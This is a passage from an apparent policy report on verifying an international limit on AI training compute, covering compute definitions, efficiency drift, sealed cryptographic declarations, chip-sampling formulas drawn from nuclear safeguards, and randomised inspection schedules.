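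Generated training data is harder to account for. A developer can have one model write text and then train a new model on it, or use the first model to filter poor documents out of existing data. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) describes both as ways to turn extra inference into better pre-training. A model with 100 billion parameters uses about 2 × 10^23 FLOP to write a trillion tokens, while training a 10-billion-parameter model on that text takes only 6 × 10^22. A definition limited to computations that change parameters would seem to miss the generation, even though it uses more compute than the training. Counting the generation towards the model that trains on the text would close this gap, but inspectors would then need to know where the training data came from. Also counting the training of the model that wrote the text would go too far, because plenty of text on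 the web already comes from models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and almost any new model would break the limit by training on it.

Models that exist before the agreement need a separate rule. Scher and colleagues estimated that between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, many of them free to download. Nobody can recall those copies, so the draft caps further training of such models at 10^23 FLOP per run. Read literally, the cap would allow ten successive runs of 9 × 10^22 FLOP on the same model. A safer rule would add each new run to a running total for the model and its earlier versions.

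Counting total training compute for each model also covers split runs, because the total includes all the work, regardless of whose chips did it or where. Scher and Thiergart warn that several clusters of perhaps 5,000 chips could jointly carry out a large run, and that a cheating state would have good reason to spread out its work. Two companies could also split a run, with one training the model halfway and the other finishing it.

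### Why a fixed limit drifts

A training limit would stop developers from using ever more chips on one model, but they would still find ways to reach the same ability with less computation, so a fixed limit would allow more capable models over time.

The computation needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls each year, but estimates of how fast vary widely. Scher and colleagues use a threefold annual reduction, from a 2024 study by Ho and others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of roughly two to six times a year, also from a 2024 study. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates the reduction directly, by comparing how much computation different models needed to reach the same level of ability. Its results range from 2 to 400 times a year, with a median of about 10, and the paper calls the method quite unreliable because there are so few data points.

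| Yearly saving | Years until a 10^24 run matches one of 10^26 today | Limit in three years that would hold ability at today's 10^24 level |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 6.6 | 1.3 × 10^23 |
| 3 times | 4.2 | 3.7 × 10^22 |
| 6 times | 2.6 | 4.6 × 10^21 |
| 10 times | 2.0 | 1.0 × 10^21 |

The table assumes a steady saving in compute, which makes the negotiators' task look easier than it is. Scher and colleagues point out that a single invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven.

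Developers held at 10^24 FLOP may improve more slowly than the usual estimates imply. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the algorithmic progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes, the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and data. Both save more compute as training runs get larger, so much of what looks like progress over time may come from growing compute budgets. The evidence relies partly on extrapolation, and a government would be unwise to rely on it for its security.

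Negotiators could lower X on a schedule, but the last column shows that at a sixfold saving, the limit after three years would be below the MIRI draft's reporting threshold. Sixteen H100 chips could reach that limit in a few days. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that finding hidden chips is the first task to fail as the limit falls. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, doubt that any regime could block a fixed level of ability indefinitely. They would use verification to monitor the frontier and gain time for defences. The MIRI draft restricts research and also lets the head of its technical body change the thresholds for thirty days in an emergency, unless either power vetoes the change.

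Drift also affects what a state should record. A run too small to matter in 2027 may be of interest in 2030, and by then the developer may have deleted the evidence. Keeping records of runs somewhat below the limit is a small burden, provided the rival can't read them.

### The smallest sufficient set of declarations

Baker and colleagues divide the inspector's job into checks on declared and undeclared work. For declared work, the inspector has to confirm that the state described it accurately and that the work as described obeys the rule. For undeclared work, the inspector has to rule out both unreported jobs on declared chips and the existence of undeclared chips. A cheating state will exploit whichever of these four checks is weakest, so improving the other three does little good.

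Each check compares a declaration with reality, so the checks determine the minimum that a state must declare. To find undeclared chips, the inspector needs a list of how many chips the state has, of what type and where. To rule out unreported jobs, the inspector needs an account of each site's chip-hours that adds up to what the chips could have done. To confirm that a job happened as described, the inspector needs a record detailed enough to test. Checking whether the job obeys a training limit is simple arithmetic, for which the inspector needs each model's total FLOP and does not have to judge what the model can do.

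Baker and colleagues ask for more, including model weights, training code, and data from training and use, because they want one system that could enforce many kinds of rules. For a training limit, this material must be kept unaltered, but inspectors don't need to read most of it.

They also note that small violations can add up. A state might hide 0.6X of work at a declared site and finish the run with 0.6X on hidden chips, staying under the limit of X in each place but using 1.2X in total. They suggest a buffer, such as setting the threshold for each check at half the real limit.

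| Declared item | What it helps to establish | What it gives a rival | Least revealing form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counts | The most the state could have trained | Total computing power, and how well export controls work | National total by chip type, with site figures sealed |
| Identifiers | That nobody counts a chip twice or swaps it for another | Supply routes, if serial numbers match a maker's sales records | New tags unrelated to the maker's numbers |
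| Locations | Where inspectors can go and count | A target list | Sealed coordinates, opened before a visit |
| Owners | Who answers for a chip, and which sites work together | Commercial ties and links to the military | A code for each owner, with the name sealed |
| Workload type | How a site divides its time between training and other work | Demand for services and the pace of experiments | Broad categories, totalled over weeks |
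| Training transcripts | That a declared run happened and was the stated size | Models, methods and data | A fingerprint, with the transcript kept at home |

Baker and colleagues regard declarations about who owns chips as less sensitive than declarations about how the chips are used, because only declarations about use reveal a laboratory's models and methods. This is probably right for companies, but a government that had acquired chips through smugglers might well find ownership more sensitive to declare than use.

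Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for such agreements and found that seven included a register of chip locations, but only five included reports on how the chips are used. Under the MIRI draft, each state would have 120 days to list the location, type and quantity of the chips in every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, along with their serial numbers where available and the connections between them. It would update the list at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips.

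### How New START did it

Rivals have exchanged lists like this before. Under New START, the 2010 treaty that limited long-range nuclear weapons, the United States and Russia exchanged full data every six months on the numbers, types and locations of their missiles, launchers and bombers. Between these exchanges, they notified each other when a weapon moved or changed status. Each missile and bomber had its own identifier, so an inspector at a base could match it with its entry in the data and with earlier notifications about it.

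The states disclosed some facts only during inspections. The regular data gave warhead totals, but when inspectors arrived at a missile base, their hosts told them how many warheads each deployed missile there carried. The inspectors then chose one missile to check.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failure in the verification systems built for the INF Treaty, START and New START, though a perfectly hidden violation would not appear in the record. Baker also observes that the United States and the Soviet Union were willing to reveal where their nuclear bases were, which makes it harder to argue that data-centre addresses are too secret to share.

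New START's data exchanges depended on both governments wanting them. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, the exchanges stopped, and the treaty expired in February 2026. An AI agreement would also have far more to list. New START covered hundreds of deployed missiles and bombers on each side, whereas Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. Notifying a rival about each chip would require automated records, and a few thousand errors in them would be normal.

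### Sealing a record now and opening it later

New START's negotiators had to decide which facts to hand over and which to withhold. Cryptography offers a third option, called a commitment, in which a state fixes a record now and reveals it later or never. It would work like this for a list of data centres:

1. The inspected state writes a complete entry for each site.
2. It adds a long random number to each entry. Without this, a rival could guess. If an entry held only a chip count below a million, a laptop could try every possible value within seconds.
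3. It runs each entry through a hash function, a public procedure that turns a record of any length into a short string, such as 256 bits. Changing one digit of the record gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to work backwards or to find two records with the same string.
4. It joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then pairs the results and hashes those, until one hash is left. This structure is called a Merkle tree.
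5. It gives the final hash to the inspecting state, which now holds a fingerprint of the whole list and can read none of it.
6. When the inspectors later select an entry, the state hands over that entry, its random number and the few neighbouring hashes needed to recalculate the fingerprint. If the result matches, the entry was in the original list and nobody has changed it.

A state can open one of a million entries by providing only 20 neighbouring hashes, and the other entries stay secret. The same method works for a training transcript, with one entry for each stored stage of the run.

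A state can commit to a false list, and the list's fingerprint will still be valid. But the state must decide what to falsify before it knows which entries the inspectors will open, and it can't change the list afterwards.

The closest precedent is a proposal for North Korea in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2018). The United States wanted a full declaration of nuclear sites at the outset. North Korea had good reason to see this as a target list, which the United States would still have if the talks collapsed. Under the proposal, North Korea would seal the full declaration on the first day, hand over a cryptographic fingerprint of it and open the sites in stages as the talks progressed.

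The design also makes leaving a site off the list riskier than including it. Philippe and colleagues lay a grid over the country with the precision that New START used for coordinates, one minute of latitude and longitude, which gives squares about a mile across. Each of the 151,200 points gets a sealed entry, though they expect only 100 to 200 to contain a site. If American intelligence suspects a location, North Korea opens the entry for that point. If the entry lists the site, the site can wait for its scheduled inspection. If the entry is empty, North Korea has to admit inspectors at once to show that nothing forbidden is happening there.

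The outer layer of each entry gives the type of site, its status, and the hash of an inner layer, which lists the numbers of warheads and missiles and the amounts of uranium and plutonium. North Korea could keep the inner layer secret until just before a visit. The inspecting side contributes a random number, which proves that the declaration is no older than the talks. Each state can also propose a hash function that it trusts, and the two can be combined so that the result is secure if either function is. This would matter to governments that distrust each other's standards.

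No state has used the scheme, but researchers have kept developing the idea. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) proposes a "passport" for each warhead that combines commitments with zero-knowledge proofs, so that a state could show that its records comply with a treaty without revealing them. *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025), from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, describes how a state could act without a treaty partner by sealing a declaration of its missile silos, using public random numbers to choose some of them, and showing by satellite that those silos were empty. A government could begin testing sealed declarations for AI in the same way.

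Sealing locations would help less for AI than it would in North Korea, because the largest data centres are visible from space and often in the news, so a rival already knows their coordinates. Sealing would help more with chip counts, owners and transcripts, which satellite images don't show. A laboratory's methods lose value as others catch up, so its developers would like to keep a transcript sealed for two years. But a violator would then have had the forbidden model for two years before a rival could read the transcript.

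### Where declarations go wrong

AI chips and training runs are both hard to define precisely. Scher and colleagues admit that there is no clear line between AI chips and other advanced chips, so they define a cluster by its total computing power and memory. An owner could stay just below such a threshold, for example by keeping 15 H100s in each of a hundred buildings, so the draft also counts chips as a cluster if they are networked to work together. For runs, the agreement has to specify whether a developer who pauses, changes the data and resumes under a new name is continuing the same run or starting another. If a term is vague, honest companies will read it in their own favour, and inspectors will then find discrepancies that look like cheating.

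Chip inventories go out of date faster than missile lists did. A thousand chips that arrive the day after a quarterly update can perform about 3 × 10^24 FLOP before the next one, three times the MIRI limit. Notice of each transfer is therefore more important than the regular list. Scrapped chips need the same care, since an operator could report working chips as broken and send them elsewhere. The MIRI draft treats every broken or surplus chip as functional until somebody has certified its destruction.

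If military sites are exempt, a state can declare only that no run outside those sites exceeds the limit, and the inspecting state has to bound what the exempt chips could do without seeing them. The simplest way is to cap the number of exempt chips. At the speeds used above, 78 chips can perform 10^24 FLOP in a year, so an exempt site could hold almost no chips under a limit of 10^24 and about 7,800 under a limit of 10^26. The inspected state could declare the number and seal the rest of the entry, but inspectors would still have to confirm the number from outside, by subtracting the chips they had counted elsewhere from the chips the country had made or bought. If the national total is a million chips, a small percentage error in it is enough to hide a forbidden cluster.

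## How many chips and records to check

Inspectors can check a random sample of chips, because a list of a million is too long to check entry by entry and no state would want its rival to open every server. The sample size depends mainly on what share of the chips a violation would occupy.

### The sampling rule

Suppose a fraction f of the items on a list carries evidence of a violation. The items could be chips, or stretches of a data centre's records. An inspector picks one at random, and has a probability f of picking an item with evidence on it. If she recognises the evidence with probability s, her check finds the violation with probability f × s and misses it with probability 1 − f·s. When the checks are independent, n of them all miss with probability (1 − f·s)^n, so

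detection probability = 1 − (1 − f·s)^n

To reach a detection probability p, inspectors need

n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − f·s)

A 95 per cent chance of detection requires roughly 3/(f·s) checks, where f is the share of items that carry evidence and s is the chance that checking such an item reveals it. If one item in a hundred carries evidence and every check works, about 300 checks are enough.

In an illustrative case with round numbers, a state declares 1,000,000 chips, each delivering 4 × 10^14 FLOP a second, and inspectors want to find a forbidden training run of 10^26 FLOP that takes no more than 90 days. In that time one chip performs about 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP, so the run needs about 32,000 chips, or 3.2 per cent of the stock. If checking a chip always reveals whether it was used in the run, 92 random checks have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that was. If the limit is 10^24 FLOP,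 a violator needs only about 320 chips, and inspectors need about 9,300 checks for the same chance.

| Change to the example | Chips in the run | Share of the stock | Checks for 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32,150 | 3.2% | 92 |
| Limit of 10^25 FLOP | 3,215 | 0.32% | 931 |
| Limit of 10^24 FLOP | 322 | 0.032% | about 9,300 |
| Chips 2.5 times as fast | 12,860 | 1.3% | 232 |
| Window of one year | 7,930 | 0.79% | 377 |
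| Stock of 5 million chips | 32,150 | 0.64% | 465 |
| Each check works half the time | 32,150 | 3.2% | 185 |

A larger national stock of chips raises the number of checks needed only because the training run then uses a smaller share of the stock. If a state had ten million chips and used 320,000 of them for a larger violation, 92 checks would still be enough. For the same reason, a poll of a large country needs hardly more respondents than a poll of a small one.

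A violator who takes a year needs fewer chips, so inspectors need more checks to find them (377 in the row for the longer window). But inspectors can spread those checks over the year, at about 94 a quarter. Taking longer therefore helps the violator very little, provided the evidence stays on the chips and inspectors keep drawing new samples, though some detections will come later.

The required detection level also affects the number of checks less than the training limit does. If a round lasts 90 days, the detection levels of 27, 50 and 83 per cent from the earlier invented examples require 10, 22 and 55 checks. Lowering the limit from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP multiplies each of these numbers by about a hundred. Negotiators who want to keep inspections light should therefore spend more time on the limit than on whether to demand 80 or 95 per cent confidence.

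### How nuclear inspectors choose a sample

The rule above allows an inspector to pick the same item twice, which hardly matters with a million chips. It does matter in a storeroom with 100 containers, because every sound container she rules out makes the remaining ones more suspect. If D of N items are bad and she checks n different ones, the exact probability of missing all the bad ones is

[(N − D) / N] × [(N − D − 1) / (N − 1)] × … × [(N − D − n + 1) / (N − n + 1)]

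The IAEA, the International Atomic Energy Agency, inspects civilian nuclear material around the world to check that states are not diverting it to weapons. Its 2022 glossary gives a simpler formula for the sample size:

n = N(1 − β^(1/D)), rounded up

Here β is the accepted probability of missing a diversion. D is the smallest number of containers a state would have to empty to obtain a set amount of material. The agency calculates D by dividing that amount by the average content of a container.

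With 5 bad containers among 100 and β at 5 per cent, the rule for very large lists calls for 59 checks, the IAEA formula for 46, and the exact calculation for 45. The agency's inspectors adopted this kind of approximate formula in the early 1990s because they could work it out on a pocket calculator, according to Lee, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Investigation of Revised Sampling Method for on-site National Safeguards Inspection*. Using data from a fuel fabrication plant, they found that it leads to somewhat larger samples than necessary, which does not reduce the chance of catching a bad container.

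The set amount is usually one "significant quantity", which the IAEA defines as the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be excluded, allowing for losses in manufacture. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) points out that many people mistake it for the minimum needed for a bomb. The US Department of Energy, which makes different assumptions about the adversary, uses 4 kilograms for plutonium.

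A smaller significant quantity means more inspection work. Suppose 500 containers hold 2 kilograms of plutonium each, and inspectors want a 50 per cent chance of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity. If that quantity is 8 kilograms, a state must empty four containers to obtain it, and inspectors need to check 80. If it is 4 kilograms, the state need empty only two, and inspectors need to check 147. Moore estimates that halving the significant quantity would also require inspections about twice as often, which makes any change a political matter for an agency that is chronically short of money.

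For a training limit, the IAEA formula uses the ceiling X in place of the significant quantity, and the amount one chip can compute in the window in place of a container's contents. In the million-chip example, it then gives 94 checks instead of 92. Negotiators would choose X partly for what a model trained with that much computation can do, but their choice would also set the inspectors' budget.

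The target probability of detecting a violation is a matter of judgement. The IAEA glossary uses 50 per cent as an example for one kind of check on fresh reactor fuel. According to Lee and colleagues, the agency accepts a higher chance of missing a diversion when it finds the state more credible and the plant less sensitive. Two rivals policing each other's AI work would presumably allow each other very little of that leeway at first.

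A state may also take a little nuclear material from many containers instead of emptying a few. This leaves more bad containers to find but makes each harder to recognise, so the IAEA uses more precise measurements to look for small losses. A state could similarly run the forbidden job on 320,000 chips for a tenth of the time. If inspectors examine one random moment in each chip's history, f becomes ten times larger and s ten times smaller, so the violator gains nothing. If they can see each chip's whole history for the period, spreading the job makes it easier to find.

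### Shavit's calculation for AI chips

The idea of sampling AI chips in this way goes back to Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, whose title refers to a language model. He proposed that software built into each chip save a fingerprint of the model in its memory at random moments. Inspectors would collect the fingerprints from a random sample of chips and compare them with the training runs that the owner had reported. With some of his symbols changed to avoid confusion with those above, the number of chips to inspect is

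n ≥ {ln(1 − p) / ln[1 − (H / aTC)(1 − e^(−rm))]} × (m / T)

where

- n is the number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period;
- p is the detection probability that inspectors want;
- H is the size of the run in FLOP;
- a is the FLOP that one chip can perform in a day;
- T is the length of the run in days;
- C is the number of chips the state owns;
- r is the average number of fingerprints a chip saves per day;
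- m is the length of a monitoring period in days.

This formula applies the same sampling rule. H/aT is the smallest number of chips that could finish the run in time, and dividing it by C gives the fraction f. The term 1 − e^(−rm) is the probability that a chip saved at least one fingerprint during the period, so it replaces s. The factor m/T spreads the checks over the periods a long run would cover.

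In the million-chip example, suppose each chip saves a fingerprint every ten days on average and inspectors take a sample every 30 days. The formula gives 33 chips a month, or 99 over the 90 days. The total is slightly more than 92 because about one chip in twenty saves no fingerprint in a given month.

Shavit also calculated whether a violator could make detection less likely by changing the number of chips. Training on a hundredth of the chips for a hundred times as long reduced the probability of detection by less than 5 per cent. Using more chips for less time, in the hope that many would save no fingerprint, made detection more likely.

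His own estimates assume chips that run at the full speed of an H100 and a 90 per cent chance of detection. For an owner with 100,000 chips, inspectors would need to check about 770 a year to catch runs of 10^25 FLOP, and about 60 a year to catch runs slightly above 10^26. In a world with ten million chips, each three times as fast, catching a 10^25 run anywhere would take about 232,000 checks a year. If one inspector can check a thousand chips a year, that would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. The count of 20.2 million chips cited earlier is twice the stock he assumed, so at the same chip speed the number of inspectors would also double.

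Under any training limit, a fingerprint from early in a forbidden run comes from a model that has not yet passed the limit, so the owner could claim to have stopped there. Shavit therefore guarantees detection only for runs of at least 2H, whose second half produces incriminating fingerprints. Inspectors who want to catch a run just over the limit can set H at half the limit, which roughly doubles the number of checks.

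The weak point is the assumption that chip logs are trustworthy. Shavit acknowledged that an owner with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat its security. He relied on inspectors to notice such attacks, since most leave physical traces. He also saw no easy way to tell training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt from logging for now. If the guarantee covered only the logged chips, a state could cheat by training on the exempt ones.

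In later, more skeptical work, Baker and colleagues conclude that the security features on current AI chips, and probably on the next generation, are unlikely to withstand a determined state. They cite a graduate student who in 2020 used a laptop to break a highly certified Intel security component. Because fixing such flaws could mean replacing millions of chips, they also consider equipment outside the chips, which specialists could design for security alone.

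Newer proposals also tend to rely less on sampling and more on monitoring every chip in a known data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a regime that combines on-site inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and repeat runs of declared work. The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues would have operators switch off any chips whose use nobody could verify. Continuous monitoring doesn't depend on the size of the run the way sampling does, but it costs more and gives the inspecting state much closer access to the work.

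Even then, inspectors would need to sample, because they could not examine everything the equipment recorded. A million chips produce about 2.2 billion chip-hours in 90 days, and the forbidden run in the example takes up 3.2 per cent of them. An inspector who tests 92 chip-hours, chosen at random from complete records, has the same 95 per cent chance of finding it. The same calculation applies within a single declared run: if the owner has falsified 5 per cent of the segments in a training transcript, testing 59 random segments has a 95 per cent chance of exposing at least one. Testing a segment without reading it is a separate problem. Somebody must also check that the recording equipment is intact, and random inspections are a cheap way to do that.

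### Chips come in buildings

So far, we have treated each check as an independent draw from one national list. In practice, inspectors travel to buildings, and the chips used in a large training run are usually close together.

Suppose the million chips are in 100 data centres of 10,000 each, and the forbidden run fills three of them and part of a fourth. A team that checks 20 chips at each of five random sites makes 100 checks but has only about a 19 per cent chance of finding the run, because it will probably miss all four sites. Checking more chips at the same five sites would hardly help.

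The figure of 92 checks holds when inspectors draw the chips from the whole list, which would spread the checks over about 60 of the 100 sites. Nearly all the effort would go into reaching the chips. Shavit suggests that operators could instead ship the selected servers to a neutral place for inspection, after removing parts that hold sensitive data, such as storage. This would keep foreign inspectors out of the buildings, but operators would still have to pull servers from about 60 sites.

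If the limit were 10^24 FLOP, a training run that reached it could fit in a single data centre and use only 3.2 per cent of the chips there. Inspectors would therefore have to visit nearly every site and check about 92 chips at each, or more than 9,000 in total.

Specialists in export controls have made similar estimates for a simpler job, checking that chips sold abroad are still where the buyer said they would be. Grunewald, in *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, proposes that private auditors visit data centres, count the servers and pick a few at random to inspect more closely. About 70 inspections a month per million chips would give a 95 per cent chance of detecting the diversion of a random chip within six months, provided that auditors visited larger sites more often. This would cost about $2.5 million a year, or 0.005 per cent of the chips' purchase price. ChinaTalk's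 *How to enforce the chip ban* estimates that 5,000 inspections a year would give more than 90 per cent confidence that nobody was smuggling chips by the thousand.

For comparison, the American export control agency makes about 1,500 checks a year on all kinds of goods. Checking what a chip has computed takes longer than confirming that it is there, so these costs are a lower bound for a training limit. They are still small enough to suggest that money would not be the main obstacle. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* argues that export checks could test the methods that broader AI agreements would need. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as ready for use now, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

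### Where to check more often

Giving every chip an equal chance of inspection makes sense only if all chips are equally useful to a violator. The IAEA has the same problem with containers of nuclear material. It sorts them into groups of similar items and treats the items in each group as identical, although their contents vary. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* models a state that takes everything from as few containers as possible. A state that wanted to hide a training run would similarly choose its fastest chips.

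Suppose 200,000 of the million chips are five times as fast as the rest. A violator needs only about 6,400 of the fast chips, so inspectors who sample all chips at the same rate need 465 checks. If they sample fast and slow chips separately, they need only 166 checks, 92 among the fast chips and 74 among the slow ones. This gives them about a 95 per cent chance of detecting a violator that uses fast chips, slow chips or a mixture. Inspectors are then five times as likely to check a given fast chip as a given slow one, so the general rule is to sample in proportion to computing power.

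Other features of a site can justify extra checks. A site with a very fast internal network is better suited to training, and a site run by a leading laboratory has the staff to do it. Inspectors may also want to return to a site where they found discrepancies in the records last time. But extra checks at one site should not reduce the others below their minimum, because the inspected state may work out the pattern and hide a run where checks are few. If inspectors in the original example gave 83 of their 92 checks to one half of the country's chips and only 9 to the other half, a run hidden in the second half would have a 45 per cent chance of detection instead of 95 per cent.

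Inspectors can't leave out small sites either, because a run could be split across them, as Scher and Thiergart warn. A government could also order companies to pool their chips. Suppose ten companies own 100,000 chips each. If the whole run were inside one company, it would fill almost a third of that company's chips, and an inspector would find it with 8 checks there. If all ten contributed equally, 8 checks at one company would have only a 23 per cent chance of finding it. Shavit proposes treating all the owners as one, which for a training limit means drawing the sample from the national list.

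### What a small sample reveals

In the basic example, inspectors open fewer than one chip in ten thousand each quarter. That seems very good for states that fear espionage, but it depends on two conditions that extra checks cannot meet.

One requirement is a complete list of chips, because a chip missing from the list cannot be selected for checking. If half of the chips in the forbidden run are missing, the 92 checks give a 77 per cent chance of detection instead of 95. If all of them are missing, no number of checks will detect the run. The run needs only 32,000 chips, and smugglers probably brought more than 100,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 alone, according to a Center for a New American Security estimate cited by Grunewald. Baker notes that nuclear safeguards designed around declared facilities repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones.

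The other is reliable evidence on each chip. Inspectors can make up for checks that sometimes fail at random by doing more of them, but this doesn't help against a trick that defeats every check in the same way. If there is a 20 per cent chance that the inspected state can falsify all its chip logs without leaving a trace, the chance of detection can't exceed 80 per cent, however many logs inspectors read. That is below the 83 per cent needed when a lead in AI is worth nearly everything. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* describes a cruder trick, in which smugglers pass audits by showing inspectors non-functional replica servers while the real chips are elsewhere. An inspector who only counts boxes would miss this, so each check should confirm the chip's identity and have it run a computation.

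More checks also produce more false alarms. If one honest chip in a hundred looks suspicious because of a fault or a clerical error, 92 checks have a 60 per cent chance of producing at least one false alarm. 9,300 checks would produce about 93 every quarter, and the inspected state would have to explain each one to a distrustful rival.

Sampling protects the contents of the chips much better than their locations. Even if the inspected state seals its list of chips with a commitment, each entry it opens shows where a chip is. With 92 new draws every quarter, a year of inspections would reveal about 97 of the 100 sites in the example. A state that joined such an agreement should therefore assume that its rival will soon have a fairly complete map of its data centres, but will learn almost nothing about most of the work inside them.

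Under a lower limit of 10^24 FLOP, inspectors would examine about 37,000 chips a year, nearly 4 per cent of the stock, and visit practically every data centre every quarter. At Shavit's rate of a thousand chips per inspector, this would take only about 37 people. The inspected state would then probably worry more about what inspectors could learn from so many visits than about the cost of receiving them.

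## How to keep inspections unpredictable

The sample sizes above are sufficient only if the inspected state cannot predict where or when inspectors will go. A state that knew the schedule could pause a forbidden run before each visit, or move it to a building that inspectors didn't plan to enter. Keeping the schedule secret helps, but the state can still count the visits and learn from them. Inspectors therefore need a plan that works even if the state observes everything they do.

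### The basic inspection game

Mathematicians took up this problem in the early 1960s. Dresher's *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (1962) modelled an inspector who may examine a fixed number of items or events, such as goods from an assembly line or tremors under a nuclear test ban. Such models are now called inspection games. Their purpose is to find the best inspection scheme, ideally one that leads the other side to comply (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, *Inspection games in arms control*, 1996).

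*On the Inspection Game*, by Ferguson and Melolidakis, describes the simplest version of the problem. An inspector has m visits to spread over n periods. The violator knows m, sees each visit as it happens, and must cheat in exactly one period. The inspector catches him only if she visits in that period. With the best random schedule, she catches him with probability m/n.

Take three visits over twelve months. The inspector makes every set of three months equally likely, which means that each month she visits with a probability equal to visits left divided by months left. If the violator cheats in January, she catches him with probability 3/12, or one in four. If he waits to see what happens, his risk in February is 2/11 after a January visit and 3/11 otherwise. The average is 1/4 × 2/11 + 3/4 × 3/11, which is again one in four. The same thing happens for any m and n:

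(m/n) × (m − 1)/(n − 1) + (1 − m/n) × m/(n − 1) = m/n

So the violator gains nothing by watching the inspector. The inspector can't raise her chance of catching him above m/n either, because he can pick his month at random before the year begins, and any three visits then have a one in four chance of including that month.

### When the visits run out

A state that wants to cheat can comply until the inspector has used every visit, and then break the limit. Under the plan above, the third and last visit comes before December in 75 per cent of years. A state that waits this way succeeds as often as one that cheats at random, but with no risk of being caught.

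The inspector should respond by holding visits back. She can do this if the punishment is heavy, because even a small chance of a visit then deters cheating in the early months. *Recursive Inspection Games* (Von Stengel, 2014) gives a formula for how much to hold back. If the violator would lose as much by being caught as he would gain by succeeding, the best plan lowers from 75 to 55 per cent the chance that the visits run out while he can still cheat. If he would lose four times as much as he would gain, the chance falls to 22 per cent.

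In 1966 Michael Maschler asked what would happen if an inspector announced her odds of visiting in advance, bound herself to them, and let a random device such as a roulette wheel decide in each period whether she goes. Nobody could predict the next visit, and her rival's best response would be to comply for as long as she had visits left. Without that commitment, an inspector who expected compliance would be tempted to save her visits, and her rival would expect this and sometimes cheat. The commitment leaves the rival no worse off, and the inspector gains because even a violation she catches means the agreement has failed. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) calls this approach leadership and argues that it applies naturally to inspections.

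Two governments could therefore publish how likely a visit is in any given week without losing anything. They would still have to deal with the time after the last permitted visit. New START had this weakness because both sides knew how many visits remained. *New START Treaty Inspection Activities Treaty Year Two* shows that by October 2012 the United States had used nine of its ten visits to bases with deployed weapons. The treaty year ran until February, so after the tenth visit Russian commanders would have known that no American could count warheads at their bases until then.

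Von Stengel suggests that the treaty set an overall frequency of inspections instead of a fixed number, with a public random device to decide each case. If a weekly draw called for a visit with a probability of 18/52, or about 35 per cent, there would be an average of 18 visits a year, and the host could never know that a visit was the last. However, the number would vary, usually between about 11 and 25, and a host might resent a year with 25.

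A forbidden training run could also proceed in stages, with pauses between them. The model covers repeated violations with different rewards, such as a series of thefts of nuclear material in which the last completes a bomb. If the penalty is proportional to the reward, the inspector's best plan doesn't depend on how many violations have already succeeded, which she has no way of knowing.

### Evidence that outlasts the run

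In all these games, the inspector has to arrive while the violation is going on. If a data centre keeps records, inspectors can also detect a violation after it has ended.

A state with 20 large data centres might accept 18 visits a year, each to a site drawn at random. If it runs a forbidden job at one site for 13 weeks, an average of 4.5 visits fall within those weeks, and each has a 1 in 20 chance of being to that site. If inspectors can detect the job only while it is running, the chance of detection is 1 − 0.95^4.5, or about 20 per cent. If the site keeps logs that nobody can alter without leaving a trace, inspectors can find the evidence on any visit there after the run has started. The chance of detection then rises to 1 − 0.95^18, or about 60 per cent, if all 18 visits come after the start.

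Logs make inspectors much more likely to detect cheating, but only after the run has finished, so they don't help inspectors stop it. The chance of detection is still about 20 per cent at 13 weeks, then rises to 37 per cent at 26 weeks and 50 per cent at 39.

In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) also expect that data centre visits could detect forbidden training only if the chips kept some form of activity log. The doubts about the security of today's chips apply here too, so a device outside the chip might have to keep the log instead. Either way, the operator could hand over a hash of each day's log, as with the sealed declarations described earlier. The agreement should also treat a missing stretch of log as a failed check, because otherwise a violator would erase the incriminating entries.

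A site that inspectors have just visited should go straight back into the draw. Sending the 18 visits to 18 different sites would raise the 60 per cent to 90, but each site would be free from inspection for the rest of the year after its visit, and a violator could start a run there the next morning.

### A draw that neither side can bias

Under New START, each side chose for itself which base to visit. Free choice lets the inspecting state act on intelligence. It also lets that state pick the data centre with the most interesting secrets, and people who try to choose at random tend to fall into patterns. A joint random draw avoids both problems. Rival states have not used one for AI, but it needs only standard cryptography:

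1. The two states agree on a numbered list of, say, 20 sites. A site with more computing power can occupy several places on the list.
2. Each state picks a secret random number and sends the other a hash of it. This commits both of them.
3. When both hashes have arrived, each state reveals its number, and the other checks it against the hash.
4. They add the two numbers and divide by 20. The remainder selects the site.

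If the numbers were 7,314 and 2,951, the sum would be 10,265 and the remainder 5, so inspectors would go to site 5. In practice, the numbers would have to be far longer so that they are hard to guess. The result is random as long as either number is, so each state needs to trust only that its own number is random.

This version has two flaws. The state that reveals second sees the result first and can stop the process if it dislikes it. The inspected state also learns the site as soon as the inspectors do, which gives it extra warning.

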